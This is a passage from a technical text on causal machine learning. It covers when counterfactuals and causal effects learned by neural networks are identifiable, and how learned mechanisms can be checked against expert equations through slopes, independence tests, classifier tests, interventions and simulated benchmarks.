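This equivalence allows a modeller to test identifiability by training networks. The procedure trains two models with the same graph. Both must match the data, but one is trained to minimize the effect of interest and the other to maximize it. If the two effects are equal, the effect is identifiable and the procedure returns the common value. Otherwise it reports failure. For the variables X and Y above, with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause, the two models would give effects of 0.4 and 0.9.

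With unlimited data and perfect training, the procedure classifies every effect correctly. In practice, the model that maximizes the effect minimizes

average of −log P(v) − λ·log P(y | do(x))

where v is a recorded case. The first term rewards fit and the second rewards a large effect. For the other model, log(1 − P(y | do(x))) replaces the last logarithm. The weight λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001 over 3,000 passes through the data, so that fit dominates by the end. Because the two effects never meet exactly, the researchers call an effect identifiable if the remaining gap is below a threshold, such as 0.03.

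The test used eight simulated systems, four with an identifiable effect and four without. When the effect was unidentifiable, the gap opened quickly and stayed wide. When it was identifiable, the gap closed slowly, so stopping too early would have made the effect look unidentifiable.

They also trained a model that ignored the graph and treated observing X as equivalent to setting it. Its fit improved with more data, like that of the model that used the graph, but it failed to learn the correct effect in three of the four identifiable systems. In the fourth, observing X and setting X give the same answer.

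In 2022, Xia and colleagues extended the procedure to counterfactuals and to any mixture of observational and experimental data. In the example of the treatment that raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60%, one counterfactual question is whether an untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered with treatment. The probability is 1 under one of the two mechanisms described earlier and 0 under the other, so the search would end with these two values and report failure. The average effect, a gain of 20 percentage points, is identifiable from the same data.

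One study tested 32 combinations of causal graph, available data and target quantity, such as the effect of a treatment on the people who took it. A neural model trained by maximum likelihood did slightly better than an adversarially trained one when the quantity was identifiable, and much worse when it was not. It seemed to lean towards classifying every quantity as identifiable. Wrongly classifying a quantity as identifiable is the more dangerous mistake, because the user then receives a precise number that the data do not support.

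### Two mechanisms that fit the same data

The same problem arises with continuous variables, even in a very simple system. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give an example in which a fair coin determines T, and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. Two models share the mechanism for T = 1 and differ for T = 0:

| Model | Y when T = 1 | Y when T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | U | U − 1 |
| Flip | U | −U |

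In both models, Y is uniform between 0 and 1 when T = 1 and uniform between −1 and 0 when T = 0, so they generate identical data.

If T = 0 and Y = −0.3 in some case, the two models give different values for what Y would have been with T = 1. In the shift model, U − 1 = −0.3, so U = 0.7 and Y would have been 0.7. In the flip model, −U = −0.3, so U = 0.3 and Y would have been 0.3. For a general observation y, the shift model gives 1 + y and the flip model gives −y. These values are equal only at y = −0.5, and on average they differ by 0.5, half the width of Y's range when T = 1.

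More data would not distinguish the shift model from the flip model, even though the causal graph is correct and there is no hidden common cause. Well-chosen interventions can separate some rival models, but these two predict the same distribution of Y under every intervention on T. They differ in how they pair the cases under one value of T with the cases under the other. The shift model preserves the ranking of cases, so a case with a high Y for T = 0 would also have had a high Y for T = 1. The flip model reverses the ranking, so the same case would have had a low Y for T = 1.

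### One noise term and a fixed direction

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the counterfactual is identifiable if the variable is a single number with one noise term and its mechanism is strictly monotone in that noise, in the same direction for every value of the parents. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the parents and that the functions and distributions are smooth. Chaochao Lu and colleagues had proved the result in a different way in 2020.

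The proof compares two models that both fit the data and both increase with the noise. Replacing each noise value with its percentile puts the noise of both models on the same scale, uniform between 0 and 1. Call the rescaled noise terms Z₁ and Z₂. For parents t, each observation corresponds to exactly one value of each, so

Z₂ = s(Z₁, t)

for some function s that increases with Z₁. Because the noise is independent of the parents, Z₁ and Z₂ are both uniform even among cases with parents t, and each has a density of 1. The formula for the density of a transformed variable then gives

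1 = 1 · ∂s/∂z₁

The slope of s is therefore 1, so Z₂ = Z₁ + H(t), where H(t) depends only on the parents. Since both noise terms average 1/2, H(t) = 0 and Z₂ = Z₁. The two models assign the same noise percentile to every case, so they predict the same counterfactual.

The counterfactual can be written directly in terms of the data:

y′ = F_t′⁻¹(F_t(y))

Here F_t(y) is the fraction of cases with parents t whose outcome is at most y. The modeller finds the percentile of the observed outcome among cases with the old parents, then takes the outcome at the same percentile among cases with the new parents. The digit with thickness 2.5 and intensity 180 had U ≈ 0.87, which puts it at about the 81st percentile for its thickness. The 81st percentile at thickness 3 is an intensity of 218, which matches the earlier result from the formula. Any increasing model that fits these data well must give nearly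 the same answer, whatever its architecture.

Only the assumption of a fixed direction rules out the flip model, and the data cannot confirm that assumption because the flip model fits them as well as the shift model does. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the system. In medicine, it would often be a strong claim. For a blood pressure drug, it would mean that among patients with the same recorded traits, the one with the highest pressure without the drug would also have the highest pressure with it.

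In some mechanisms, the direction in which noise moves the outcome depends on the input. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) gives the example of robots handling objects, where the same small disturbance can push an object one way or the other depending on how the robot touches it. The paper's simplest example is Y := sgn(X)·U, where sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X, and U is standard normal. The rival formula Y := U fits the same data. If we observe X = 1 and Y = 2 and ask what Y would have been had X been −1, the first formula gives −2 and the rival gives 2.

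Tan and colleagues replace the fixed direction with two other conditions. The mechanism must be invertible for each value of the parents, and the translation between the noise terms of any two models that fit the data must not depend on the parents. Together, these conditions make all counterfactuals identifiable. But the second condition is hard to meet, because for every mechanism that changes direction, another mechanism always increases and fits the same data. Ruling it out still requires outside knowledge.

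A network that can learn a different direction for each value of the parents did much better than monotone models on simulated mechanisms with an abrupt reversal. Its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model. Since either direction fits the observations, the improvement presumably came from biases in the network and its training that happened to suit the simulations.

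### Two or more noise terms

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also show that the guarantee breaks down when a mechanism has more than one noise term. Suppose U consists of two independent standard normal numbers. Their joint distribution is perfectly round, so rotating U by any angle leaves it unchanged. Take the true mechanism f, divide the possible parent values into two groups, A and B, and define a rival:

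f′(U, t) = f(U, t) for t in A

f′(U, t) = f(R(U), t) for t in B

where R is a rotation. The rival generates exactly the same data for every value of the parents. But a counterfactual that moves a case from A to B now passes through the rotation and generally comes out differently. The exception is a mechanism whose output never changes when U rotates, and such a mechanism needs only one noise term in the first place.

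Let Y = (U₁, U₂) when T = 0 and Y = (U₁ + 3, U₂) when T = 1. A case with T = 0 and Y = (1, 0) would have had Y = (4, 0) under T = 1. A rival model that rotates the noise by 90 degrees when T = 1 gives (3, 1) instead, and one that rotates it by 180 degrees gives (2, 0). Depending on the rotation, the outcome for this case under T = 1 can be any point on the circle of radius 1 around (3, 0).

Requiring the mechanism to be smooth does not rule out these alternatives, because when the parent is a continuous quantity such as thickness, the angle of rotation can increase gradually with it.

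This matters most for images. The variational autoencoder for the digits used a code of 16 independent, normally distributed numbers. A decoder that rotated the code for thick digits, paired with an encoder that undid the rotation, could achieve the same value of the training objective. With such a decoder, making a digit thicker might also change the handwriting. The published counterfactuals preserved the handwriting, but the training objective alone did not guarantee that.

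### Measuring the worst disagreement

Proving identifiability for every new set of assumptions takes a lot of work, and a small error may not matter. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose measuring how wrong a trained model's counterfactuals could be. After training a model in the usual way, they train a second model of the same type to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first model's counterfactuals as much as possible. The size of this disagreement estimates how wrong the first model would be if the second were correct.

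In their first attempt, training was unstable because the disagreement could grow without limit. They instead minimized

loss of fit + (disagreement − target)²

for a range of targets. If the fit starts to worsen as soon as the target rises above zero, the counterfactuals are identifiable under the assumptions built into the model. If the fit stays good up to some target, the counterfactual error could be at least that large.

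The disagreement was scaled so that 1 is roughly the average squared change that the intervention produces. A prediction that the intervention would change nothing would therefore have an error of about 1.

The first test used the formula for the intensity of the digits, which satisfies the conditions of the monotone theorem. The fit worsened as soon as the researchers required any disagreement, as the theorem implies. For the second test, they built a mechanism from a randomly initialized network, with two noise terms and two outputs, and fitted adversarially trained generators to it. The fit deteriorated only once the disagreement reached about 1. A model could therefore match these data and still predict counterfactuals no better than assuming that nothing would have changed.

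The test searches only the family of models that the modeller has chosen. In the digits experiment, both flows had the same functional form as the true formula. The altered formula that replaces U with −U above a thickness of 2.75 was outside that family, so the test could not have found it. Training can also miss a rival model within the family. A small disagreement is therefore reassuring only if the modeller trusts both the assumptions and the search, but a large one is solid evidence of a problem.

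### Flows and exogenous isomorphism

The results so far concern one mechanism at a time. Javaloy and colleagues give a theorem for a flow that models all the variables at once. It makes four assumptions:

- The SCM has no loops, and the modeller knows a causal order.
- The noise terms are independent of one another.
- The function from noise to data is invertible, and both it and its inverse are differentiable.
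- The flow matches the observational distribution exactly.

Each noise term that the flow recovers is then an invertible function of the corresponding true noise term:

ûᵢ = hᵢ(uᵢ)

The flow may stretch or relabel each variable's noise, but it cannot mix the noise of different variables. Running the flow forwards undoes these changes, so the counterfactuals are correct. The flow's dependencies must also match the causal graph, even if the modeller supplied only the causal order of the variables.

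The theorem requires an exact fit, which is hard to achieve. With limited data, a misfit too small to notice can still hide a sizeable error, so CAREFL's poor counterfactuals on the five-variable chain do not contradict the theorem.

The theorem relies on flows that always increase with the noise. For continuous variables, this follows almost automatically from the assumption of a differentiable inverse. As a parent such as thickness changes gradually, a mechanism can't switch from increasing to decreasing without passing through a point where a small change in the noise has no effect, and the assumption excludes such points. The assumption doesn't prevent a switch when the parent is binary, because the parent has no values between 0 and 1. The shift and flip models are both smooth in U for each value of T. Adding random noise to T to make it continuous doesn't help, because the mechanism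 can still jump where one category ends and the next begins.

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, make the requirement about direction explicit. They also define how similar two models must be to agree on every counterfactual. Two SCMs with mechanisms fᵢ and gᵢ are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and each noise term has a one-to-one relabelling hᵢ such that

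gᵢ(pa, hᵢ(uᵢ)) = fᵢ(pa, uᵢ)

for all values of the parents. The relabelling must also turn the noise distribution of one model into that of the other. Crucially, hᵢ cannot depend on the parents. This is where the shift and flip models fail, since matching their noise requires h(u) = u when T = 1 and h(u) = 1 − u when T = 0.

Isomorphic models imply the same counterfactuals. If two such models have matching noise and undergo the same intervention, the first variable in the causal order takes the same value in both. The next variable also takes the same value, because its parents have the same values and its noise matches, and so on down the order. Since the noise distributions match too, every probability is the same.

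Chen and Du prove that four assumptions determine an SCM up to isomorphism: the noise terms are independent, the causal order is known, the observational distribution is known and has positive density everywhere, and each mechanism is monotone in its noise, in the same direction for all parent values. If a variable is a list of numbers, its mechanism must also be triangular, meaning that each component depends on its own noise and the noise of earlier components, but not of later ones. These conditions exclude the rotations, which either mix later noise into earlier components or reverse a direction for some parent values.

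The triangular assumption requires an order for the components, and different orders can give different counterfactuals. The pixels of an image have no natural order. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a different restriction for high-dimensional variables such as images, based on optimal transport. An optimal transport map turns one distribution into another while moving the probability as short a distance as possible. This restriction also singles out one mechanism, but *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) shows that the resulting counterfactuals can depend on the modeller's choice of noise distribution.

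### Testing the assumption with other variables

Modellers usually cannot check whether they have chosen the right class of mechanism. Braun and colleagues show that a partial check is possible with another variable V that is related to the noise but does not otherwise affect the outcome.

Suppose that in the shift and flip example we also observe V, which records whether U is above 0.5. When T = 1, cases with U above 0.5 have Y between 0.5 and 1. When T = 0, the shift model puts Y for these cases between −0.5 and 0, and the flip model puts it between −1 and −0.5. We can therefore tell which model is wrong by looking at Y in the cases where T = 0 and V records that U is above 0.5.

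An alternative counterfactual map fits the data if it differs from the true one only by a transformation that leaves the outcome distribution unchanged for every value of V. The more these distributions vary with V, the fewer such transformations exist. In a simulation with two-dimensional outcomes, V divided the cases into groups. With one group, any outcome was a possible counterfactual. With two groups, only two outcomes were possible, and with four groups, only the true one was.

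The modeller tests a proposed mechanism by using it to recover the noise for treated and untreated cases. Among cases with the same V, the recovered noise should have the same distribution in both groups. If the distributions differ, either the mechanism is wrong or V affects the outcome directly.

Braun and colleagues applied the test to ACTG 175, a randomized trial of HIV drugs. They compared 532 patients who took zidovudine with 522 who took zidovudine and didanosine. The outcome was the patient's CD4 and CD8 immune cell counts after 20 weeks, and V was the same counts before treatment, divided into nine groups. They fitted two triangular flows, one for each ordering of the counts, and an optimal transport map. All three passed the test easily and predicted that adding didanosine would raise the CD4 count of almost every patient and barely change CD8.

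The researchers altered the mechanisms to see how large an error the test could detect. The test firmly rejected a mirror-image version and every rotation of 30 degrees or more, but no rotation of 10 degrees or less. The three fitted mechanisms differed by less than the test could detect. The trial therefore rules out badly wrong pairings of outcomes but does not show which of the three mechanisms is correct. Even this conclusion assumes that the earlier cell counts are related to the later ones only through the patient's underlying immune state.

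### What can be compared with an expert equation

A network and an expert equation can be compared most directly when the noise is additive. If the noise is also independent of the parents, the mechanism equals the average that least squares estimates, up to a constant. Any two functions that fit the data exactly can then differ only by a constant on the support, and setting the average noise to zero fixes that constant. A modeller can plot a network fitted by least squares against an expert equation, such as the curve for respiration and temperature, and read off the difference at each temperature in the data. If the difference is larger than the statistical error, the equation is wrong there, the network has not fitted the average properly, or an assumption is false.

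*CAFE* (Han, Lin et al., 2026) proves that under additive noise, the observational distribution and a compatible causal graph together determine each individual's counterfactual. But more than one graph may be compatible with the distribution, so the choice of graph is an assumption. Suppose that X and Y are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. Then Y := 0.6X + noise and X := 0.6Y + noise fit the data equally well. For a case with X = 1 and Y = 1, setting X to 2 gives Y = 1.6 if X causes Y, and leaves Y at 1 if Y causes X. Han and colleagues train a network to return a probability distribution over such answers instead of choosing one graph. Comparing a fitted mechanism with an expert equation requires knowing the direction of the arrow first, because regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.6 even if X does not cause Y.

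When the noise isn't additive, no single curve represents the mechanism, and the modeller has to choose features that the data determine. At each value of the parents, the expert equation and the network both imply a distribution for x, so the modeller can compare averages, medians and spreads, provided each comparison uses the same feature from both. At thickness 3, for example, the digit formula with U = 0 gives the median intensity, 204, while the average is about 202. Comparing a perfect network's average with the formula at U = 0 would therefore show an error of about 2 even though the network is correct.

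The network should not be judged on its noise coefficient either, because data cannot determine it. The expert formula contains 0.5U, where U has a standard deviation of 1, but a network with a coefficient of 0.25 and noise with twice the spread would produce the same data. Percentiles avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the noise is scaled. If the mechanism always increases with the noise, the curve through the 81st percentile at each thickness shows what would happen to a digit at that percentile as its strokes became thicker, and it should match the expert formula at U ≈ 0.87. If the direction of the noise's effect might change, the curve still describes the population correctly, but individual digits need not follow it.

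## How a learned function is compared with an equation

An expert equation may have two or three constants, while a trained network has thousands of weights. Searching the weights for counterparts to the constants usually fails, because very different weights can produce the same function.

### Why the weights are the wrong thing to read

*DAGMA-DCE* (Waxman, Butler and Djurić, 2024) examines a common way of interpreting a network's weights. Some programs that search for a causal graph, including DAGMA, fit a network to each variable with the other variables as inputs. They measure the strength of each possible arrow by the size of the weights that connect the input to the network's first layer, and delete any arrow whose strength is below a threshold. This rule is correct when an input's first-layer weights are all zero, because the input then has no effect. Two lemmas in the paper show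 that the rule can be badly wrong in other cases.

Lemma 1 concerns networks whose units apply the logistic function σ. However small the first-layer weights of an input have to be, some network with weights that small still gives the input as large an effect as one likes, because later layers can magnify a weak signal. For example, the function

f(x) = 4000·σ(0.001x) − 2000

has a first-layer weight of only 0.001, yet it equals x to within 0.1 for every x between −100 and 100. Making the two large numbers a hundred times larger gives a slope of about 100 near zero with the same first-layer weight. Waxman and colleagues concede that training may be unlikely to produce such a network.

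Lemma 2 concerns ordinary networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, 3·ReLU(2x) and 0.03·ReLU(200x) are the same function, with a slope of 6 for positive x, but their first-layer weights are 2 and 200. If an input has any effect, its first-layer weights can therefore have any size without changing the function.

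Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which consist of learned one-variable curves that a modeller can plot, have a similar problem. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) points out that doubling the height of an inner curve and halving the input of the next curve leaves the whole function unchanged. The error of the whole function is therefore well defined, but a modeller can't interpret the height of an inner curve by itself.

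Waxman and colleagues also tested DAGMA on simulated data from a random graph with ten variables and about 20 arrows. Every mechanism was linear, with coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in size, so the true strength of each arrow was its coefficient. They tried five settings of DAGMA's penalty on extra arrows and kept the one whose estimated strengths were closest to the true ones. DAGMA found the graph with only one wrong arrow, but its estimated strengths bore no clear relation to the coefficients and were unpredictably too high for some arrows and too low for others.

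They propose measuring strength by the slope of the learned function instead:

strength of xᵢ → xⱼ = √( (1/N) · Σₙ (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ at case n)² )

This measure is the root-mean-square slope over the N recorded cases. For a linear mechanism it equals the coefficient's absolute value, and regions without data do not affect it. A version of DAGMA that uses this measure recovered the ten-variable graph perfectly without any tuning of the penalty, and its estimated strengths were close to the true coefficients. Because the threshold has units, such as millimetres of mercury per milligram of a drug, an expert can choose a sensible value for it.

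In larger simulations with nonlinear mechanisms, the old and new measures ranked the arrows quite differently, with average rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.74 on two kinds of data. The new measure takes longer to compute because it uses the slope for every input at every case. It is also unsuitable for discrete variables because a network's slope between two category labels is arbitrary.

*EML-CD*, which represents mechanisms as trees of formulas, cites both lemmas to claim that extracting causal mechanisms from network weights is ill-posed. The lemmas show only that the size of the first-layer weights does not measure an effect and that one function can have many sets of weights. Anyone with the weights can still compute the function's output and slope at any input, which is how the new measure works. The lemmas do not address whether that function is the true mechanism, since that depends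 on the data and assumptions discussed in the previous section.

A fair comparison uses quantities that do not depend on which set of weights training produced, such as outputs, slopes, recovered noise and generated data.

### A constructed example

The following example is made up, with no real experiment behind it. Let s be the concentration of a chemical and v the rate at which an enzyme converts it. The expert equation has the Michaelis–Menten form, which biochemists use for such reactions, and a network has learned a different curve:

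Expert: v = 10s/(2 + s)

Learned: v = 5(1 − e^(−s))

| s | Expert rate | Learned rate | Expert slope | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 3.20 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.32 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

The two curves nearly coincide at low concentrations because both equal 5s − 2.5s² plus smaller terms. At high concentrations the expert rate approaches 10 and the learned rate approaches 5.

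Suppose that the expert equation is correct and that measured rates scatter around it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. The network was trained only on concentrations from 0 to 1. A modeller can check the network on new cases spread evenly over that same range or over a wider one, from 0 to 10.

### Differences in output

The most direct check is to evaluate the learned function and the equation at the same parent values and average the squared difference over the support. *EML-CD* does this on held-out cases in simulations with known mechanisms. In the enzyme example, the root-mean-square difference is 0.07 over the narrow range and 2.2 over the wide one.

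An average difference of 0.07 is small next to noise of 0.5, but the difference grows from almost nothing at s = 0 to 0.17 at s = 1, the edge of the training data. A plot of the difference would show this trend, which a single average hides. Training several networks from different random starts also helps, because a gap between a network and the equation is weak evidence about the equation if it is no larger than the differences among the networks.

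When a variable has several parents, the support consists of the combinations of parent values that occur in the data. Hot days and frozen soil may each be common in a dataset but never occur together, so a comparison at that combination would test only how the network extrapolates.

Correlation is a poor substitute for the difference between two curves because it ignores errors of scale and offset. It is adequate for comparing the shapes of learned and true curves, which is how *EML-CD* uses it. Over the wide range, the two enzyme curves have a correlation of 0.93, even though one levels off at half the height of the other.

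### Slopes, signs and monotonicity

Two curves can have similar values but different slopes. At s = 1, the two enzyme curves differ by 5% in rate and 17% in slope. The slope gives the effect of adding a little more of the chemical, so the network's estimate of that effect would be noticeably wrong even inside its training range.

Slopes are also more sensitive than heights to harmless flaws. Adding 0.01·sin(100s) to a curve changes its height by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. A modeller should therefore compare slopes over steps large enough to matter in practice, such as the change in rate when s rises by 0.2.

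Experts often know only the direction of an effect. The modeller can then check whether the learned slope has the right sign everywhere on the support. When *EML-CD* fitted formulas to measurements of signalling proteins, the slope for the effect of Raf on Mek was positive throughout, which agrees with established biology. For another pair, PKC and P38, the slope changed sign, ranging from about −5.4 to 2.3, which an expert might question.

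Checking sign or monotonicity does not detect the network's error in the enzyme example, because both curves rise at every concentration. The root-mean-square slope over the wide range barely shows it either, at 1.29 for the expert equation and 1.12 for the network, even though the expert slope at s = 8 is more than a hundred times the network's. This measure suits its original purpose, deciding whether an arrow belongs in the graph, but comparing two mechanisms requires the signed slope across the whole input range.

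### Independence of the recovered noise

A learned function can also be checked by its residuals, which are the observed values minus the function's predictions. If the noise is additive and the function is correct, the residuals are independent of the parents. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) uses this to find the order of the variables in a graph, by regressing each variable on the others and testing the residuals for independence. When the graph is already known, the same two steps test the mechanism.

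The usual test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of cases i and j, one number Kᵢⱼ measures how similar their parents are, and another, Lᵢⱼ, measures how similar their noise values are. A common choice is

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. The noise values have a formula of the same kind. After centring both tables of numbers so that every row and column averages zero, the estimate is

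HSIC = (1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ·Lᵢⱼ

The sum is large if cases with similar parents tend to have similar noise. With this choice of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the noise and the parents are independent. To judge a value from limited data, the modeller shuffles the noise values among the cases many times and recalculates HSIC after each shuffle. If the original HSIC is higher than 95% of the recalculated values, that is evidence of dependence at the usual 5% level.

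The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect dependence that correlation misses. If y = x² and x is symmetric around zero, the best-fitting straight line is flat, and its residuals have zero correlation with x even though x determines them completely. *On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models* (2013) uses HSIC to test whether residuals depend on x, which can reveal that an equation has the wrong form.

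In the enzyme example, the noise recovered with the learned curve has a correlation of only about 0.10 with s over the narrow range. An ordinary correlation test would need about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. Over the wide range, the recovered noise averages 3 at s = 8, which is six times the true noise's standard deviation, so a few high-concentration cases would reveal the error.

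The independence test can raise a false alarm even when the model is right. A network fitted to limited data is always slightly off, and its error is a function of the parents, so the recovered noise depends on them too. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, warned that the standard threshold may be too strict for this reason. Fitting the network on one part of the data and testing on the rest does not solve the problem. Wornbard, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametrically Efficient Inference for Kernel Measures of Noise Heterogeneity*, found that small training portions led to too many false alarms, while large ones left too few cases for the test to detect real dependence. In one simulation, the false-alarm rate was acceptable only when 80% of the data went to training, and the test then had very little power. Their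 own version estimates and corrects for the distortion that fitting error causes in the dependence measure. It controlled false alarms better and had more power.

Passing the test means much less for mechanisms without additive noise. Mooij and colleagues prove that independent noise can be constructed for almost any pair of continuous variables X and Y. The noise is the percentile of Y among cases with the same X, which is uniformly distributed whatever the value of X. The same construction works with X and Y exchanged. A flexible normalizing flow that fits the data perfectly will therefore pass even if it assumes the wrong causal direction. If the flow fails, it has not fitted the data.

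HSIC is often impractical for images because the noise has too many dimensions. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) instead trains linear classifiers to predict each parent from the recovered noise and tests them on held-out images. Training draws noise independently of the parents, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee that noise recovered from a real image is independent of them. If the classifiers do no better than chance, the noise could still carry information about the parents that a linear classifier can't detect.

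### Generated data and real data

A mechanism can also generate data, which the modeller compares with real cases. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a way to do this with a classifier:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated cases, and label each one.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the others to tell real from generated.
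4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If real and generated cases have the same distribution, a classifier can exceed 50% accuracy only by luck. With m held-out cases, its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). For 1,000 cases that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The cases that the classifier labels most confidently show where the two distributions differ.

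To test a single mechanism, the modeller should feed it real parent values and give the classifier both those values and the output. Otherwise the network might produce the right overall distribution of rates but match them to the wrong concentrations.

Even an ideal classifier would reach only 52% accuracy over the narrow range of the enzyme example. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power gives about a 36% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 held-out cases, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 cases. The classifier is less sensitive here than the correlation test because it tests for every kind of difference at once. Over the wide range, an ideal classifier would reach 89% accuracy, and a few dozen cases would be plenty.

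An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. Even models whose data match perfectly can give different counterfactuals. For example, the shift and flip models from the previous section generate identical data, so no classifier could separate them.

### Predicting real interventions

A model that confuses correlation with causation can pass all the checks so far. A stronger check sets a variable to a chosen value in the real system, measures what happens, and compares the result with the model's prediction when the same variable is set to that value.

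Eslami (2026) explains in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* that a model that matches the true distribution under every intervention in a set is equivalent to the true SCM for that set. Experiments with those interventions single out the true SCM only if every rival under consideration disagrees with it on at least one of them and the comparison can detect the disagreement. For example, comparing average treatment effects would not distinguish two models that predict the same average but different amounts of variation among patients.

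The choice of intervention matters more than the number of repetitions. In the enzyme example, an experimenter who sets s to 0.5 would need more than 1,800 measurements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the true average rate from the network's prediction. Setting s to 8 makes the two differ by 3, or six standard deviations of the noise, so a single measurement would nearly always be enough.

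Published evaluations rarely allow this kind of comparison across models. Poinsot and colleagues found that researchers had tested deep causal models with different datasets, metrics and kinds of question, partly because many of the models could not perform abduction automatically. They call for a common simulator that draws graphs, noise and mechanisms at random, because hand-picked test systems may favour one design.

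### Conversion to a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data or the outputs of a trained network. It usually scores candidates on accuracy and length, since a long enough formula can fit any dataset. If the search returns the expert's formula, the result is easy to read and gives a prediction for every input, including those outside the support.

A formula fitted to the network's outputs is the easiest result to misread. For the enzyme, a search using outputs for s between 0 and 1 might return a ratio like the expert's, a cubic polynomial, or 5(1 − e^(−s)), depending on how it weighs accuracy against length. All three would fit well in this range but give very different rates at s = 8. Finding a simple formula therefore adds no evidence about what happens outside the range of the data.

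The search method also affects which equation is found. One approach builds a fixed tree of simple operations and adjusts its numbers by gradient descent, as in training a neural network. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) concludes that the design of such a tree biases which formulas it can recover. *EML-CD*, which also uses trees, acknowledges that different random starts can give different equations for the same arrow. We can put more trust in a formula found repeatedly, from many starts and different subsets of the data, than in one found only once.

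Two formulas can look different but define the same function. The expert equation 10s/(2 + s), for example, equals 10 − 20/(2 + s), so a modeller should compare values and slopes before concluding that a search has found a new law.

### When the expert equation may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the expert equation is true. In practice it may be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show whether the error is in the network or the equation, and the network's training data aren't always enough to tell.

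A hidden common cause can make a wrong function fit the data better than the correct equation. In the earlier example with the unrecorded cause H, where X := H + A and Y := X + H + B, the expert's equation has the correct slope of 1, while the network learns a slope of 1.5. The network nevertheless predicts held-out data better. It also passes the independence test, because Y − 1.5X is independent of X. The expert's equation fails the test because Y − X equals H + B, which has a correlation of 0.5 with X. Only an experiment that sets X would show that the expert was right.

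Even without hidden causes, an independence test can fail either because the equation has the wrong form or because the noise really depends on the parents, as when an instrument is less precise at high readings. *On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models* explains that these are hard to separate because testing the noise requires assuming that the equation is right, and many tests of the equation require assuming that the noise is independent.

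Resolving a mismatch therefore requires evidence that was not used to write the equation or train the network. Suppose an experimenter sets the chemical's concentration to 8 and measures a rate of about 5.0, as the network predicted. The expert equation has failed, but there could be several reasons.

- The form may be right and the constants wrong. With 5.7 and 0.8 in place of 10 and 2, the expert's formula stays within 0.3 of the learned curve for every s from 0 to 10.
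- The chemical may slow the enzyme down at high concentrations, which happens with some real enzymes. The formula v = 10s/(2 + s + 3s²/32) gives 1.98 at s = 0.5 and exactly 5 at s = 8, and then keeps falling.
- The instrument may be unable to register rates above 5. The expert equation would then be right about the enzyme, and the network right only about the readings.

Eslami proposes running the experiment for which the remaining models' predictions differ most, after allowing for its cost. Repeating the measurement at s = 8 would not help to choose among these models. At s = 16, the original equation predicts a rate of 8.9, the learned curve 5.0 and the slowed enzyme 3.8, so a few measurements there would separate all three. The version with new constants predicts 5.4, so separating it from the learned curve would take more measurements.

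The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models if each experiment can split the remaining models into two well-separated groups of similar size, but almost in proportion to the number of models if each can eliminate only one or two. Eslami's guarantees also assume that the true model is among the candidates. An experimenter who has not considered that the instrument might be faulty would read 5.0 at s = 16 as well and settle on the learned curve, so the third source should include a different way of measuring the rate.

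## Experiments in which the true equation is known

In a simulation, researchers write every mechanism themselves, so they can compare a learned function with the true one at any input, but few do. Most studies instead score the data a model generates, its answers to causal questions, or its causal graph, and a model with the wrong function can do well on all three.

### How a simulated benchmark is made

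Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025), in *CausalProfiler*, describe a program that builds test systems at random. The user first chooses limits, such as the number of variables, the density of arrows, the family of functions and the type of noise. The program then works in five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph without loops, and hide some of the variables if the user wants hidden causes.
2. Give each variable a noise distribution and a mechanism, such as a weighted sum with random coefficients or a small neural network with random weights.
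3. Run the mechanisms in causal order to generate a dataset.
4. Pick a causal question, such as the average effect of one variable on another, and calculate the right answer from the true mechanisms.
5. Give the data and the question to the method under test, and compare its answer with the right one.

The true functions are available in every experiment, but the score depends only on the answers. A method that learned y = x when the true function is y = x³ would still get the effect of raising x from 0 to 1 exactly right.

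Panayiotou and colleagues used the program to compare four kinds of causal model on systems of 15 to 20 variables, with 1,000 training cases each. They drew 500 systems for each family of functions. The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated average effects.

| Model | Linear mechanisms | Small random networks as mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based causal model | 0.153 | 0.028 |
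| Neural causal model | 0.462 | 0.011 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 |
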